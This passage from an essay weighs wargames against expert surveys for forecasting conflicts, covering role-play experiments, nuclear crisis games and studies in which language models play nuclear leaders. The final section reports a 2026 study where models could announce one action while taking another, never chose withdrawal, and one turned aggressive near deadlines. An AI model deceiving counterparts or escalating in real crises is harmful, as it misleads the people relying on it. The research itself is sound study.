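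Before play, each team estimates the chance of war. It knows that its own four precautions are defensive, and it thinks the other side has a 2 per cent chance of misreading each one. It doesn't expect to misread any of the other side's precautions, so it puts the chance of war at 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent. But when they play, each team misreads one in ten of the other's precautions, and more than half of the games end in war.

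| Precautions that could be misread | Chance of misreading each | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| One side's four, as each team assumed | 2% | 8% |
| Both sides' eight, at the rate the teams assumed | 2% | 15% |
| Both sides' eight, at the rate seen in play | 10% | 57% |
| Both sides' eight, if real governments are more careful | 1% | 8% |

An analyst could find part of the difference without a game by combining the two teams' fears. This gives 15 per cent, because each team had counted only half of the moves. The rest comes from the rate of misreading, which neither team could have reported. Each team knew what its own precautions meant, so it couldn't judge how often the other would misread them.

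The organiser could still avoid a full game by showing each team the other's precautions without explanation, asking what the team thought they meant, and calculating the chance of war from the answers. This would work if the organiser knew which eight precautions to show. It would also be partly a wargame, since two separated groups would be reacting to each other's moves.

The last row of the table is a problem for defenders of games. Players may be jumpier than real governments, which have more time and more to lose. If real governments misread only one precaution in a hundred, the true chance of war is about 8 per cent. In that case the teams were nearly right before they played, though for the wrong reasons, and the game would have given them a much less accurate belief. Running the game only once, as Rubel says is usual, would add another problem. Even if the players misread one precaution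 in ten, 43 per cent of games would end peacefully, and a sponsor who saw one of those might learn nothing about the danger.

### A ceiling on what a game can reveal

Information theory can make precise the sceptics' claim that nothing comes out of a game that didn't go in. Let W be the fact about the world that a sponsor wants to know, such as whether a real crisis would end in war. Let K be everything the participants and materials bring to the game, including beliefs, habits, briefing papers and rules. Let G be the record of the game. The mutual information between W and G, written I(W;G), measures how much knowing G reduces uncertainty about W on average. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

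If W affects G only through K, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(W;G) ≤ I(W;K)

The proof is short. The information that K and G together give about W can be divided in two ways:

I(W;K) + I(W;G|K) = I(W;G) + I(W;K|G)

The term I(W;G|K) is the information G adds about W for somebody who already knows K. It is zero because W affects G only through K. The term I(W;K|G) can't be negative, so I(W;G) can't be larger than I(W;K). This is still true if the game uses dice, which make it less predictable but carry no information about Brell.

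Survey answers, S, obey the same limit, I(W;S) ≤ I(W;K), if the survey draws on the same people and materials. But the theorem doesn't determine whether G or S comes closer to the limit. Suppose two countries' coastguards each use one of two emergency radio channels, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each coastguard's officer knows only their own channel, and the sponsor wants to know whether the channels match.

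- If a survey asks both officers how likely a match is, each answers 50 per cent and the sponsor gains no information.
- If the officers try to call each other in a game, the sponsor learns the answer, which is worth one bit.
- If a survey asks each officer which channel they use, the sponsor can compare the answers and also gains one bit.
- If the officers play the game but the umpire reports the wrong result a quarter of the time, the sponsor gains only about 0.19 bits.

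Whether a wargame or a survey works better depends on how well each is run. The elicitation view is right that a wargame draws only on what its players, taken together, already know (K). But K includes much more than anyone could write on a form, including tacit knowledge and facts that nobody has yet connected.

K can even include part of the real world. Rubel points out that in some games about military command, staffs sit in separate cells and pass orders over real communications equipment. The staffs really do command, though the battle is simulated, and he would treat what happens in the command process as experimental data. If we count the staffs and their equipment as part of K, the inequality still holds, but it no longer implies that the findings restate what somebody believed.

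The inequality also does not account for the work of reasoning. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so by the theorem's measure a proof would add no information to the rules, even though a player who knows the rules would learn something from it.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about thought experiments. John Norton argues that thought experiments are picturesque arguments, so whatever they teach about the world comes from their premises, and one could reach the same conclusions without the story. James Robert Brown holds that a few thought experiments let people grasp laws of nature directly. Claus Beisbart has extended Norton's position to computer simulations. He argues that running a simulation carries out an argument from the program's assumptions, and that scientists can gain new knowledge from it because they couldn't have worked out the consequences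 unaided.

This account only partly fits a wargame. Control's ruling about the insurers followed from what one of its members already believed. But the frigate sailed, although anyone reasoning from what Brell's naval player had written that morning would have kept it in port.

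## Does acting out a conflict predict better than asking experts?

In 1996 the New Zealand government moved part of its electricity monopoly into a new private company, Contact Energy, and in 1999 it split the rest into three competing generators. Contact wanted to know how everyone would behave in the new wholesale market, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They acted so differently from how they believed real companies should and would act that they ignored the result. They then tried game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, but it didn't help. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) quotes Toby Stevenson, who managed Contact's electricity trading, as saying that the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

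If Stevenson remembered correctly, the executives' behaviour in the simulations predicted the market better than their own opinions did. But he was speaking after the event, and Green doesn't describe what the executives did. A company misled by its role-play would also have had less reason to tell anyone.

Better evidence comes from experiments on conflicts whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Armstrong (2001) reported in *Role Playing* that, across five real situations, role-players' decisions were correct 56 per cent of the time (143 predictions), while experts' opinions were correct 16 per cent of the time (172 predictions). Green reused several of Armstrong's cases, added others and invited game theorists to compete. Armstrong and Green later co-wrote the guide that recommends Delphi, so they weren't hostile to asking experts.

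### How the experiments worked

For each conflict, the researchers wrote a description that ended before the parties made their decision. They usually disguised the names, and they generally discarded the answers of anyone who identified the real case. They listed three or four possible decisions for most conflicts and six for one. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time on average.

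One set of participants, mostly university students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green calls this unaided judgement. The game theorists did the same with the same material, sent by email. Green wrote to 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent back forecasts. Their median experience was about six years, and they spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. They weren't paid, but they knew Green would publish their names, so they had some reason to try.

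The role-players, again mostly students, acted the conflict out. In the Nurses Dispute, hospital nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They read about their own roles and then about the dispute, put on name badges and stayed in character. The two sides arranged a meeting, talked privately when they wanted to, and had to accept the mediator if they hadn't settled within 30 minutes. After 45 minutes to an hour, the group matched its settlement to an option on the list. Green counted each group's decision as a single forecast. If a group ran out of time, its members said what they thought they would have decided.

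Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, suggested calling role-play of this kind "simulated interaction", and Green adopted the name. It is a stripped-down wargame with no umpire or dice, so the earlier complaints about adjudication don't apply. The players' decisions change what happens next only because the other players react to them. The description of the conflict still matters as much as any scenario does, but everyone worked from the same one.

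### Eight conflicts

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight conflicts. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were correct for novices (354 forecasts), game theorists (101) and groups of role-players (105).

| Conflict | What the parties disputed | Chance | Novices | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
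|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Dutch artists' financial support from the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | American football players' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | One American telephone company's bid for another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | How many new steel plants to buy, if any | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
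| Personal Grievance | An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Syria's damming of the Euphrates above Iraq in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | Striking nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The role-players did best in all eight rows. If the game theorists had been equally good, the chance of the role-players beating them in every row would have been (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. On average, the game theorists did no better than students who had read the same few pages, and both groups did barely better than chance.

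Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurate they thought each method would be. The 77 people who gave usable answers included business academics and students, police educators and professional conflict managers. Their median guesses were 30 per cent for novices, 40 for simulated interaction and 50 for game theorists. They were nearly right about the novices but wrongly ranked game theorists above simulated interaction. A sponsor who chose between a panel and a game on intuition would probably have made the same mistake.

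Role-players did worst on Artists Protest. The government conceded to the artists' demands, but only four of the fourteen groups reached that outcome. In his earlier paper, Green pointed out that thirteen of the fourteen reached either the actual decision or a similar one, so a reader of the results would at least have expected the artists to do well. That is a fair defence, though Green himself judged which options were similar. He later asked five outside raters to score, from 0 to 10, how useful each option in the eight conflicts would have been as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. The raters agreed with one another only modestly.

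### One play or ten

With an average accuracy of 62 per cent, a single play gives the wrong answer more than a third of the time. But Green had at least ten plays of every conflict, and the most common decision in each set was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common prediction was correct for three.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why repetition helps one method so much more. Suppose a conflict has four possible outcomes, each play has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the true one, and the mistakes fall evenly on the other three. The true outcome will then be the single most common result in about 91 per cent of sets of ten plays. If each play had only a 25 per cent chance of being right, the true outcome would be no more likely than any other to be the most common, however many plays there were. Repetition also wouldn't help if most groups made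 the same mistake, which is roughly what happened with the Dutch artists.

Military wargames usually get one play, so 62 per cent fits their situation better than seven out of eight. Repeating a simulated interaction costs little. Green estimated that writing a good description takes about 40 hours, and that ten plays by students add the equivalent of only ten hours of an expert's time, assuming a student's hour costs a sixth as much. Ten forecasts by game theorists would cost about the same. The sceptics' argument about cost is much stronger against a nine-month naval game than against simulated interaction.

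Running a role-play several times also shows how much the outcome varies. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judges gave a 12 per cent chance that the talks would end in cancellation of the contract, while 42 per cent of the role-plays ended that way. The real talks ended in cancellation, so a forecast that reported only the most common role-play outcome, agreement, would have been wrong. But the 42 per cent figure would have given a negotiator good reason to prepare for cancellation.

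### Was it expertise, time or imagination?

Green's role-players were students with no special knowledge of steel plants or the Euphrates, so their advantage can't have come from expertise. Expertise also did little for people who only read about the conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to forecast eight conflicts. Their unaided forecasts were right 32 per cent of the time, about as often as novices' forecasts. Among the game theorists, those with less than five years' experience were right slightly more often than the rest.

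*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, a commentary on Green's work by the forecasting researcher George Wright, offers a reason. According to a 2016 blog post that summarises it, Bolger and Wright examined 20 studies of expert judgement and found good performance in six, poor in nine and mixed in five. The experts who did well forecast things like the weather, horse-racing odds or the number of tricks in a hand of bridge. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts do well when a task falls within their professional experience and they can learn from it what good judgement is. Someone who forecasts rain finds out the next day whether it rained and then forecasts again, but a one-off dispute offers little chance to learn.

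The role-players also spent longer on each conflict than most readers did, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain their better predictions. In the 2005 results, game theorists who took less than 40 minutes were right 34 per cent of the time, and those who took longer were right 30 per cent.

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think about how each party to a conflict would see the situation and then predict its decision. Across nine conflicts, the naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the younger students 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for chance. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60 per cent of the time. The 2011 version of the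 study, *Role Thinking*, concludes that thinking hard about a situation isn't enough.

This is the most relevant result for Arden's foreign ministry, because role thinking is more or less what an expert on Brell does when answering a questionnaire. It also fits Schelling's complaint about theorists who play both sides in their heads. The data processing inequality puts the same kind of limit on every method, but the people who acted came much closer to it than the people who imagined acting.

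The results also weaken Levine's objection to "ersatz people". Students are poor substitutes for the military rulers of Iraq and Syria, yet nine of the ten groups that played the Water Dispute reached the actual outcome, in which Syria released more water. Six of the eight game theorists also got it right, so this was one of the easier cases. For eight groups playing Zenith Investment, Green gave the chairman's role to students who came forward as natural leaders, and the financial and planning roles to those good with numbers. Five of the eight reached the actual decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. Armstrong still recommends role-players who somewhat resemble the people they represent, and seventeen groups are too few to prove him wrong.

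### The board without an opponent

Acting out a conflict involves at least two things that reading about it doesn't: taking on a role and dealing with people who want something else. One case that Green left out of the 2005 averages helps separate their effects.

Upjohn, the maker of the drug Panalba, had a commercial interest that conflicted with the interests of its consumers. The role-players all played members of Upjohn's board and shared a purpose. Nobody played the consumers or the American drug regulator, so the board members could argue with each other but had no second party to bargain with or misread.

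| Panalba Drug Policy | Correct forecasts (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20 |
| Novices | 34 |
| Game theorists | 84 |
| Role-players | 76 |

The Upjohn case was the only one in which the game theorists beat the role-players. Green explains this with an idea from the economist Herbert Gintis, who held that people calculate their own interest in anonymous markets but behave quite differently when they deal with each other strategically. Upjohn's board wasn't negotiating with anyone, and it acted in its own interest, as standard theory assumes. Armstrong argued that the case didn't belong with the others because the parties didn't interact, and Green later agreed.

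They made that choice after seeing the results, which is a reason for some suspicion, but it doesn't change the ranking. With Panalba added to the other eight, role-players average about 63 per cent, game theorists 37 and novices 31.

The Panalba result is harder to reconcile with the interaction view than with Green's position. The role-players had no opponent, yet they were right more than twice as often as the novices who only read the case. Playing a board member was apparently enough to change people's answers. Readers may have chosen what a decent company should do, while players protected the company they were running. One game theorist who declined to take part objected that a case, presumably this one, seemed to ask for his opinions on company ethics.

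### Experience that nobody thought to use

Wright suggested an explanation that would cover Panalba as well as the other cases. Game theorists and students have both been through conflicts of their own, but a dispute over steel plants doesn't look like anything they know. In a passage quoted in the blog post, he proposed that the relevance of their experience becomes obvious to them "only when individuals are enmeshed in role-play simulations".

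Suppose a student who has never bought a steel plant reads about the Zenith investment and guesses what the managers decided. In the role-play, she is a junior member of a committee whose chairman clearly wants to go ahead. She knows from similar meetings, perhaps at a sports club, how hard it is to be the last person objecting, so she gives way, as the real managers may have done. She wouldn't have mentioned those meetings if asked beforehand what she knew that was relevant to corporate investment.

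If this is right, role-play draws out tacit knowledge. The sceptics would be correct that the forecast came from what the players brought with them, but wrong that asking the players would have produced it, because the players didn't know that their experience applied.

Wright's work on Delphi suggests an explanation other than rivalry. He and Rowe found that panelists' forecasts improve mainly when they see the reasons behind other people's forecasts. Role-players constantly hear reasons from people who are trying hard to make a case. A panel that exchanged arguments might get part of the same benefit. Some of the unaided judges in Armstrong's earlier studies discussed the conflict in pairs before answering, and the averages that include them are still close to chance, but a conversation between two outsiders is not much like a panel discussion.

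Better questions can also help people find relevant experience. Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies, in which experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the options. An administrator then derives a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were 46 per cent accurate, against 32 per cent for unaided experts. Forecasts from experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were 60 per cent accurate, almost the same as for simulated interaction.

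This is the best evidence in these studies for the elicitation view, because asking the right experts with a well-designed form worked about as well as acting. It also supports Wright's idea, since the form makes people search deliberately for the kind of experience that he thought role-play brought to mind. Arden's ministry could use the form if it knew a retired diplomat who had handled two earlier disputes over damaged cables, but not if nobody had handled any. Students in simulated interaction reached 62 per cent accuracy without knowing any comparable case.

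Wright's explanation implies that older and more experienced people should make better role-players. He proposed letting people play a conflict almost to the end, then asking them to predict both how the role-play would finish and what really happened. One of Green's sessions came close to this by accident. Ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, played the Nurses Dispute in two groups. Neither group had settled after an hour and a half, but when Green asked what they would have agreed, both chose the actual outcome. This is encouraging for Wright, but it comes from only two groups. Most of the 22 groups were made up of students, and 18 of the 22 were right, so experience could not have improved accuracy much.

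None of these experiments separates Wright's explanation from Schelling's. A test would need players who stay in role but respond alone to written accounts of the other side's moves. If they predicted as well as players with live opponents, the second team would be unnecessary, at least for forecasting. I expect solo play to work for something like Panalba, and less well for the Nurses Dispute, where each offer depended on the reaction to the last one.

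### What the critics said

In replies to Green's 2002 paper, Goodwin, and separately Erev and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. To test this, Green looked for studies in which game theorists had tried to predict real conflicts, identified the types they favoured, and found three new cases to match: Telco Takeover, Personal Grievance and the Water Dispute. He reports that the game theorists' average accuracy rose from 26 per cent on the earlier conflicts to 39 per cent on the new ones, where simulated interaction scored 63 per cent. But the game theorists' results ranged from none out of seven correct on Telco Takeover to six out of eight on the Water Dispute, so three cases can't show which types of conflict they forecast better.

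Armstrong considered a related worry, that researchers pick conflicts because they are interesting, and that interesting conflicts are the ones with surprising endings. Choosing such conflicts would make sensible forecasters look bad. If this explained the results, simulated interaction should have a smaller advantage in the easy cases. Green found no smaller advantage when he compared it with the game theorists' forecasts. Its error was 49 per cent lower than theirs in the four conflicts they found easiest and 45 per cent lower in the four they found hardest.

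Bolton objected that Green hadn't tested game theory properly, and that role-play depends on game theory because designing a role-play requires understanding the conflict's structure. The second point seems partly right, since whoever writes the description of the conflict has to decide who the parties are and what they want, and a bad choice would spoil the forecast. But those decisions take knowledge of the dispute more than knowledge of game theory, and the game theorists read the same description without benefiting as much.

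The first point is stronger, because the game theorists Green tested may not have used much game theory. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists' explanations applied it, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Green accepts that he hasn't tested formal models and that a study requiring them would settle the matter. This matters less to someone choosing between a wargame and a panel than it does to game theorists, because a panel's forecasts depend on the methods its experts actually use.

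Green (2002) maintained in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the commentators' concerns didn't threaten his conclusion, and he invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research. Armstrong, who had also asked for replication, acknowledged that the experimenters had a hypothesis beforehand and might have unintentionally influenced the participants, although he thought the design favoured the game theorists overall.

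Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Much of the role-play data was his, and he had told Green in advance, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. Armstrong's 2001 figures aren't separate confirmation, because Green's totals include many of the same plays. Independent replication would therefore be worth more than a test of another conflict by the same two researchers.

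Language models could now play the roles hundreds of times for very little money. But Green put his case descriptions online two decades ago, and the outcomes are in published articles, so a model might recall the outcome rather than reach it through role-play. Green could ask people whether they recognised a case, but a model's answer to that question would be less reliable. Using unresolved conflicts would avoid the problem. Green recommended them for human players too, because in six of his eight cases the researchers had compiled the list of options after the conflict ended.

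### From pay disputes to wargames

Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people played them. Green acknowledges this, and that he couldn't show they were representative. Four of the eight took place inside an organisation or between employers and employees, and most adults have some experience of bosses, pay and meetings. If Wright is right about where the forecasts come from, role-play should work best in these cases. The Water Dispute is the only conflict between governments. Role-play predicted it well, but it was a dispute over a shared river, and novices who only read about it could predict the outcome half the time. Players would have less experience to draw on in a nuclear crisis, or in a crisis over an AI system unlike any that exists.

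Disguising the names stopped participants from looking up the answer, but it also stopped experts from using what they knew about the particular people involved, a problem the critics don't seem to have raised. A specialist on Brell is valuable mainly for knowing things like whom the president listens to and what the navy did last time. Green's experts had to forecast the behaviour of strangers from a short description. So the experiments show that general expertise in conflict adds little, but they don't show how well a country specialist would do against a group of students.

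The fixed list of options also limits the results. It made the scoring possible, but it meant that somebody had thought of every outcome before play began. Simulated interaction was better at choosing among those outcomes, but the experiments couldn't test Schelling's theorem, which is about possibilities that nobody has thought of. If the students had played the cable crisis and insurers had stopped traffic through the strait, the students would have had to tick whichever option came closest.

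## Do the results change when the players change?

Green's students usually reached the decisions that the real parties had made, so in the conflicts he used, the role seems to have mattered more than the person playing it. An organiser can test whether this is true of a wargame by running it again with different people. Results that change with the players partly reflect who is playing, while results that change only with the scenario come mostly from the structure of the game.

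Suppose Arden's foreign ministry runs the cable game many times, with diplomats in some games and naval officers in others. A Brellian survey ship breaks the cable in half of the games, and a fishing boat breaks it in the other half. The ministry counts the games in which both sides show restraint, meaning that neither uses force.

| Games ending in restraint | Survey ship | Fishing boat | Average |
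|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Naval officers | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| **Average** | 62% | 58% | |

The player effect is the difference between the row averages, 80 − 40 = 40 points. The scenario effect is the difference between the column averages, 62 − 58 = 4 points. In this example, who plays matters far more than which vessel broke the cable. If the ministry had invited only diplomats, it would have concluded that cable crises usually end peacefully.

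A fair test changes the players and keeps everything else the same, including the umpire. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that umpires sometimes steer a game towards the outcome they want, so a new umpire could cause a change in results that seems to come from the players. Often no such test is possible because many wargames are played only once, usually with a homogeneous set of players, according to Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*.

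### Mathematicians and social scientists at RAND

In RAND's Cold War games of the 1950s, the mathematicians' games went nuclear quickly and the social scientists' games never did. But the two groups played by very different rules, which *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes in detail, so the difference in results may not be due to the players.

In the mathematicians' game, the players jointly managed nineteen countries and could see one another's boards. A table fixed the damage from hydrogen bombs. One kind of attack destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population and military forces. One game opened with hydrogen bomb attacks by the United States and the Soviet Union. The third player, "a synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. Another game ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

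The social scientists played their own game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists acted as the leaders of particular governments and could make any move the referees considered feasible. They moved in secret, though the referees could leak information or misinformation to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

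At RAND, neither the mathematicians nor the social scientists played the other side's game as a group, so the contrast between the games could come from the players, the rules, or both. There was too little mixing to separate these explanations. One political scientist joined the mathematicians' game and complained that it allowed no real political action, while physicists and economists took part in the last of the social scientists' games only as consultants.

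*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint mainly to design, arguing that a realistic game made players feel the weight of their decisions. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, gave some support for this in 1958, when he wrote that people who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in classrooms or publications usually became cautious once they had to make policy in the game. If he was right, they weren't simply acting out their stated opinions. But Davison gave no figures, and he belonged to the division that had invented the game. The mathematicians' rules also made nuclear war unusually predictable, since an attacker could look up the damage in advance. The rules could plausibly explain much of the difference, but RAND would have had to swap the two groups to find out how much.

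### The same crisis for 115 teams

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a much better test, the International Crisis Wargame, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Its 580 players took part at sites including American universities, the Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a more severe second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

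The organisers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither applied to the fourth.

No team faced an opponent, and nobody adjudicated the teams' plans. This made the results easy to compare, but it also meant a team's decisions never changed what happened next. The exercise was closer to a group survey than to the two-room games Schelling defended.

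The scenario had a large effect. The share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33 per cent in the milder crisis to 81 per cent in the severe one, and the share that used nuclear weapons rose from zero to 9 per cent. The cyber weapon mattered too. In the severe crisis, 21 per cent of the teams that had the cyber weapon and no vulnerability of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of the teams that had both and none of the teams without the cyber weapon.

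The results also varied with who was on the team. The table gives the number of teams that went on nuclear alert.

| Team | Milder crisis | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| With a nuclear expert | 23 of 60 (38%) | 39 of 48 (81%) |
| Without one | 15 of 55 (27%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |
| Average age 50 or over | 11 of 23 (48%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Average age under 30 | 2 of 13 (15%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| All male | 15 of 32 (47%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
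| Mostly female | 3 of 14 (21%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Played in Argentina | 7 of 12 (58%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Played at Tufts University | 0 of 7 (0%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

Every kind of team went on alert more often in the severe crisis. Most of the gaps between kinds of team were smaller in that crisis, and the gap associated with nuclear expertise disappeared. Perhaps people rely more on personal judgement in a mild crisis, while an invasion leads most of them to take the same precaution. But these comparisons are less reliable than the ones for the cyber weapon, because age, sex and country were not randomly assigned. Argentina and Tufts are also the two extremes among sites with more than five teams, so the difference between them is larger than usual. And every team that played both scenarios played the severe one second, so some of the apparent effect of severity may come from practice.

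The players' prior beliefs showed most clearly when teams planned to use a weapon they didn't have. In the severe crisis, just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans. The briefing hadn't told them how well such a weapon would work, so, as Schneider and colleagues point out, they were relying on their own beliefs about it. Teams that had the weapon also seemed overconfident, although the briefing described its effects as uncertain.

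Beliefs that all players share are a problem for the change-the-players test as well as for the game. Nuclear experts, cyber experts, students and members of the public all used the cyber weapon. If every kind of player overestimates cyber weapons, replacing one kind with another won't change the result, and a shared belief will look like an effect of the scenario. So results that stay the same across players are not enough to establish the interaction view. The same problem arises when the players of an AI crisis game share views about AI risk.

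### Strangers with nuclear weapons

The Project on Nuclear Gaming built SIGNAL, a game that anyone could play in a web browser. Three players each run a fictional country for five rounds and score points for building infrastructure, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. The software applies fixed rules, so no umpire can steer the game. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that paid participants played most of the sessions used for research, but about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public.

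Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 games with 1,275 players. In 216 of the games, the nuclear powers had "tailored" weapons with a low yield or an electromagnetic pulse as well as ordinary high-yield ones. In the other 209, they had only the high-yield weapons. Their model estimates the probability of nuclear use at about 73 per cent without the tailored weapons (log odds of 0.981) and about the same with them. With only 425 games, the true difference could be about eight percentage points in either direction.

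No player characteristic significantly changed the chance that a game would go nuclear. The characteristics tested were sex, age, education, politics, work in national security and self-reported knowledge of nuclear issues. Some did seem to matter for narrower questions:

- The odds of using nuclear weapons first were about 28 per cent lower for women than for men.
- They were about 26 per cent lower for players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues, though the evidence for this was weaker.
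- Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent.

Reddie and Goldblum also tested whether each player's characteristics predicted any nuclear use, first or later. The basic estimates are identical to those for whole games, but the sample is exactly twice as large, which suggests that they recorded each game's outcome for both nuclear powers. If so, this test is weak evidence about individual players, and the results for first use are more informative.

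The biggest contrast is between SIGNAL and other games. Nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games went nuclear, compared with 9 per cent of teams in the severe scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. This may be partly because SIGNAL players knew which round was the last and could attack without fear of retaliation. But even excluding the final round, about 61 per cent of games with only high-yield weapons went nuclear. SIGNAL players competed for points against strangers, while the other game's players sat in a mock cabinet, and I suspect this difference explains more of the contrast than the players' backgrounds do. But the two games also recruited different people, so this comparison has the RAND problem on a larger scale.

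SIGNAL can also be compared directly with a survey. Reddie and Goldblum gave survey respondents a choice of weapons similar to the game's and asked what they would advise in three situations: a rival's plan for a military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat. Tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, a statistically significant effect that was weaker and not significant in the game. A sponsor who relied on the survey would have been more worried about these weapons than one who relied on the game. The comparison can't show which sponsor would have been right, because there has been no real nuclear war between such countries to check against.

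### Do senior people play differently?

Reddie and Goldblum found only "negligible" differences when games had more players with a degree, relevant work experience or knowledge of the subject. They note that the political scientist Joshua Kertzer has also found little evidence of a gap between elites and other people. But "elite" usually means current or former senior policymakers, and a browser game attracts few of them.

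Reid Pauly studied 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports that players crossed the nuclear threshold in only two of them, and that elite players were more reluctant to cross it than non-elites. Pauly worked from archives and could not run the same game with different people, so differences between the scenarios may account for some of the gap.

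Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the International Crisis Wargame, told the Hoover Institution that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in games about "big strategy", where many undergraduates play much as experienced officials do. Americans of all kinds tend to begin by gathering intelligence and playing for time, while some foreign groups are more aggressive on the first move. In one game, South American officers were more likely than NATO players to attack the enemy's nuclear forces early. She suggested this was because NATO officers, unlike the South Americans, had spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability.

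These are a designer's impressions, but they suggest that students may be adequate substitutes in a game about whether a cabinet will wait or retaliate, and poor ones in a game about how to hunt a submarine. An organiser who wants to find out whether different players produce different results might also do better to recruit from several countries than from several ranks in one country.

### When the players are language models

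Language models make it easy to rerun a game, which could help test whether the results depend on the players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The models and the experts faced the same imagined crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. On the first move, they recommended how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

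The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newest model matched the experts least. Changes to the scenario had more similar effects on the experts and the models. China's posture affected the choices of both, while the weapon's accuracy affected neither.

A human team's first move also helped predict its second. Teams that acted aggressively on the first move did so on the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that first tried to calm things down. With GPT-4o, the figures were 100 and 86 per cent, a gap about half as large.

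The models failed to imitate different kinds of people, which is the task that matters most here. Lamparth and colleagues told them to simulate teams made up entirely of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", and this made no statistically significant difference to the actions they chose. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another. A sponsor who used these models to test whether results depend on who plays might have wrongly concluded that they don't.

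Newer studies compare models with each other more than with people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one action and take another. The table shows how often two of the models beat their rivals. The counts are calculated from Payne's percentages and exclude games that a model played against itself.

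| Games won | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude did far better than GPT-5.2 without a deadline and far worse with one, so the effect of changing the player depended on the scenario. GPT-5.2 looked passive in the open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have misjudged it badly. However, the samples are tiny, and winning also depends on the opponent.

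Some results held for every model. None of the three ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), changes to the game, such as letting the agents communicate, also had similar main effects across models. But agreement between models is weak evidence of how governments would behave, because developers train models on similar text, and those models may share tendencies.

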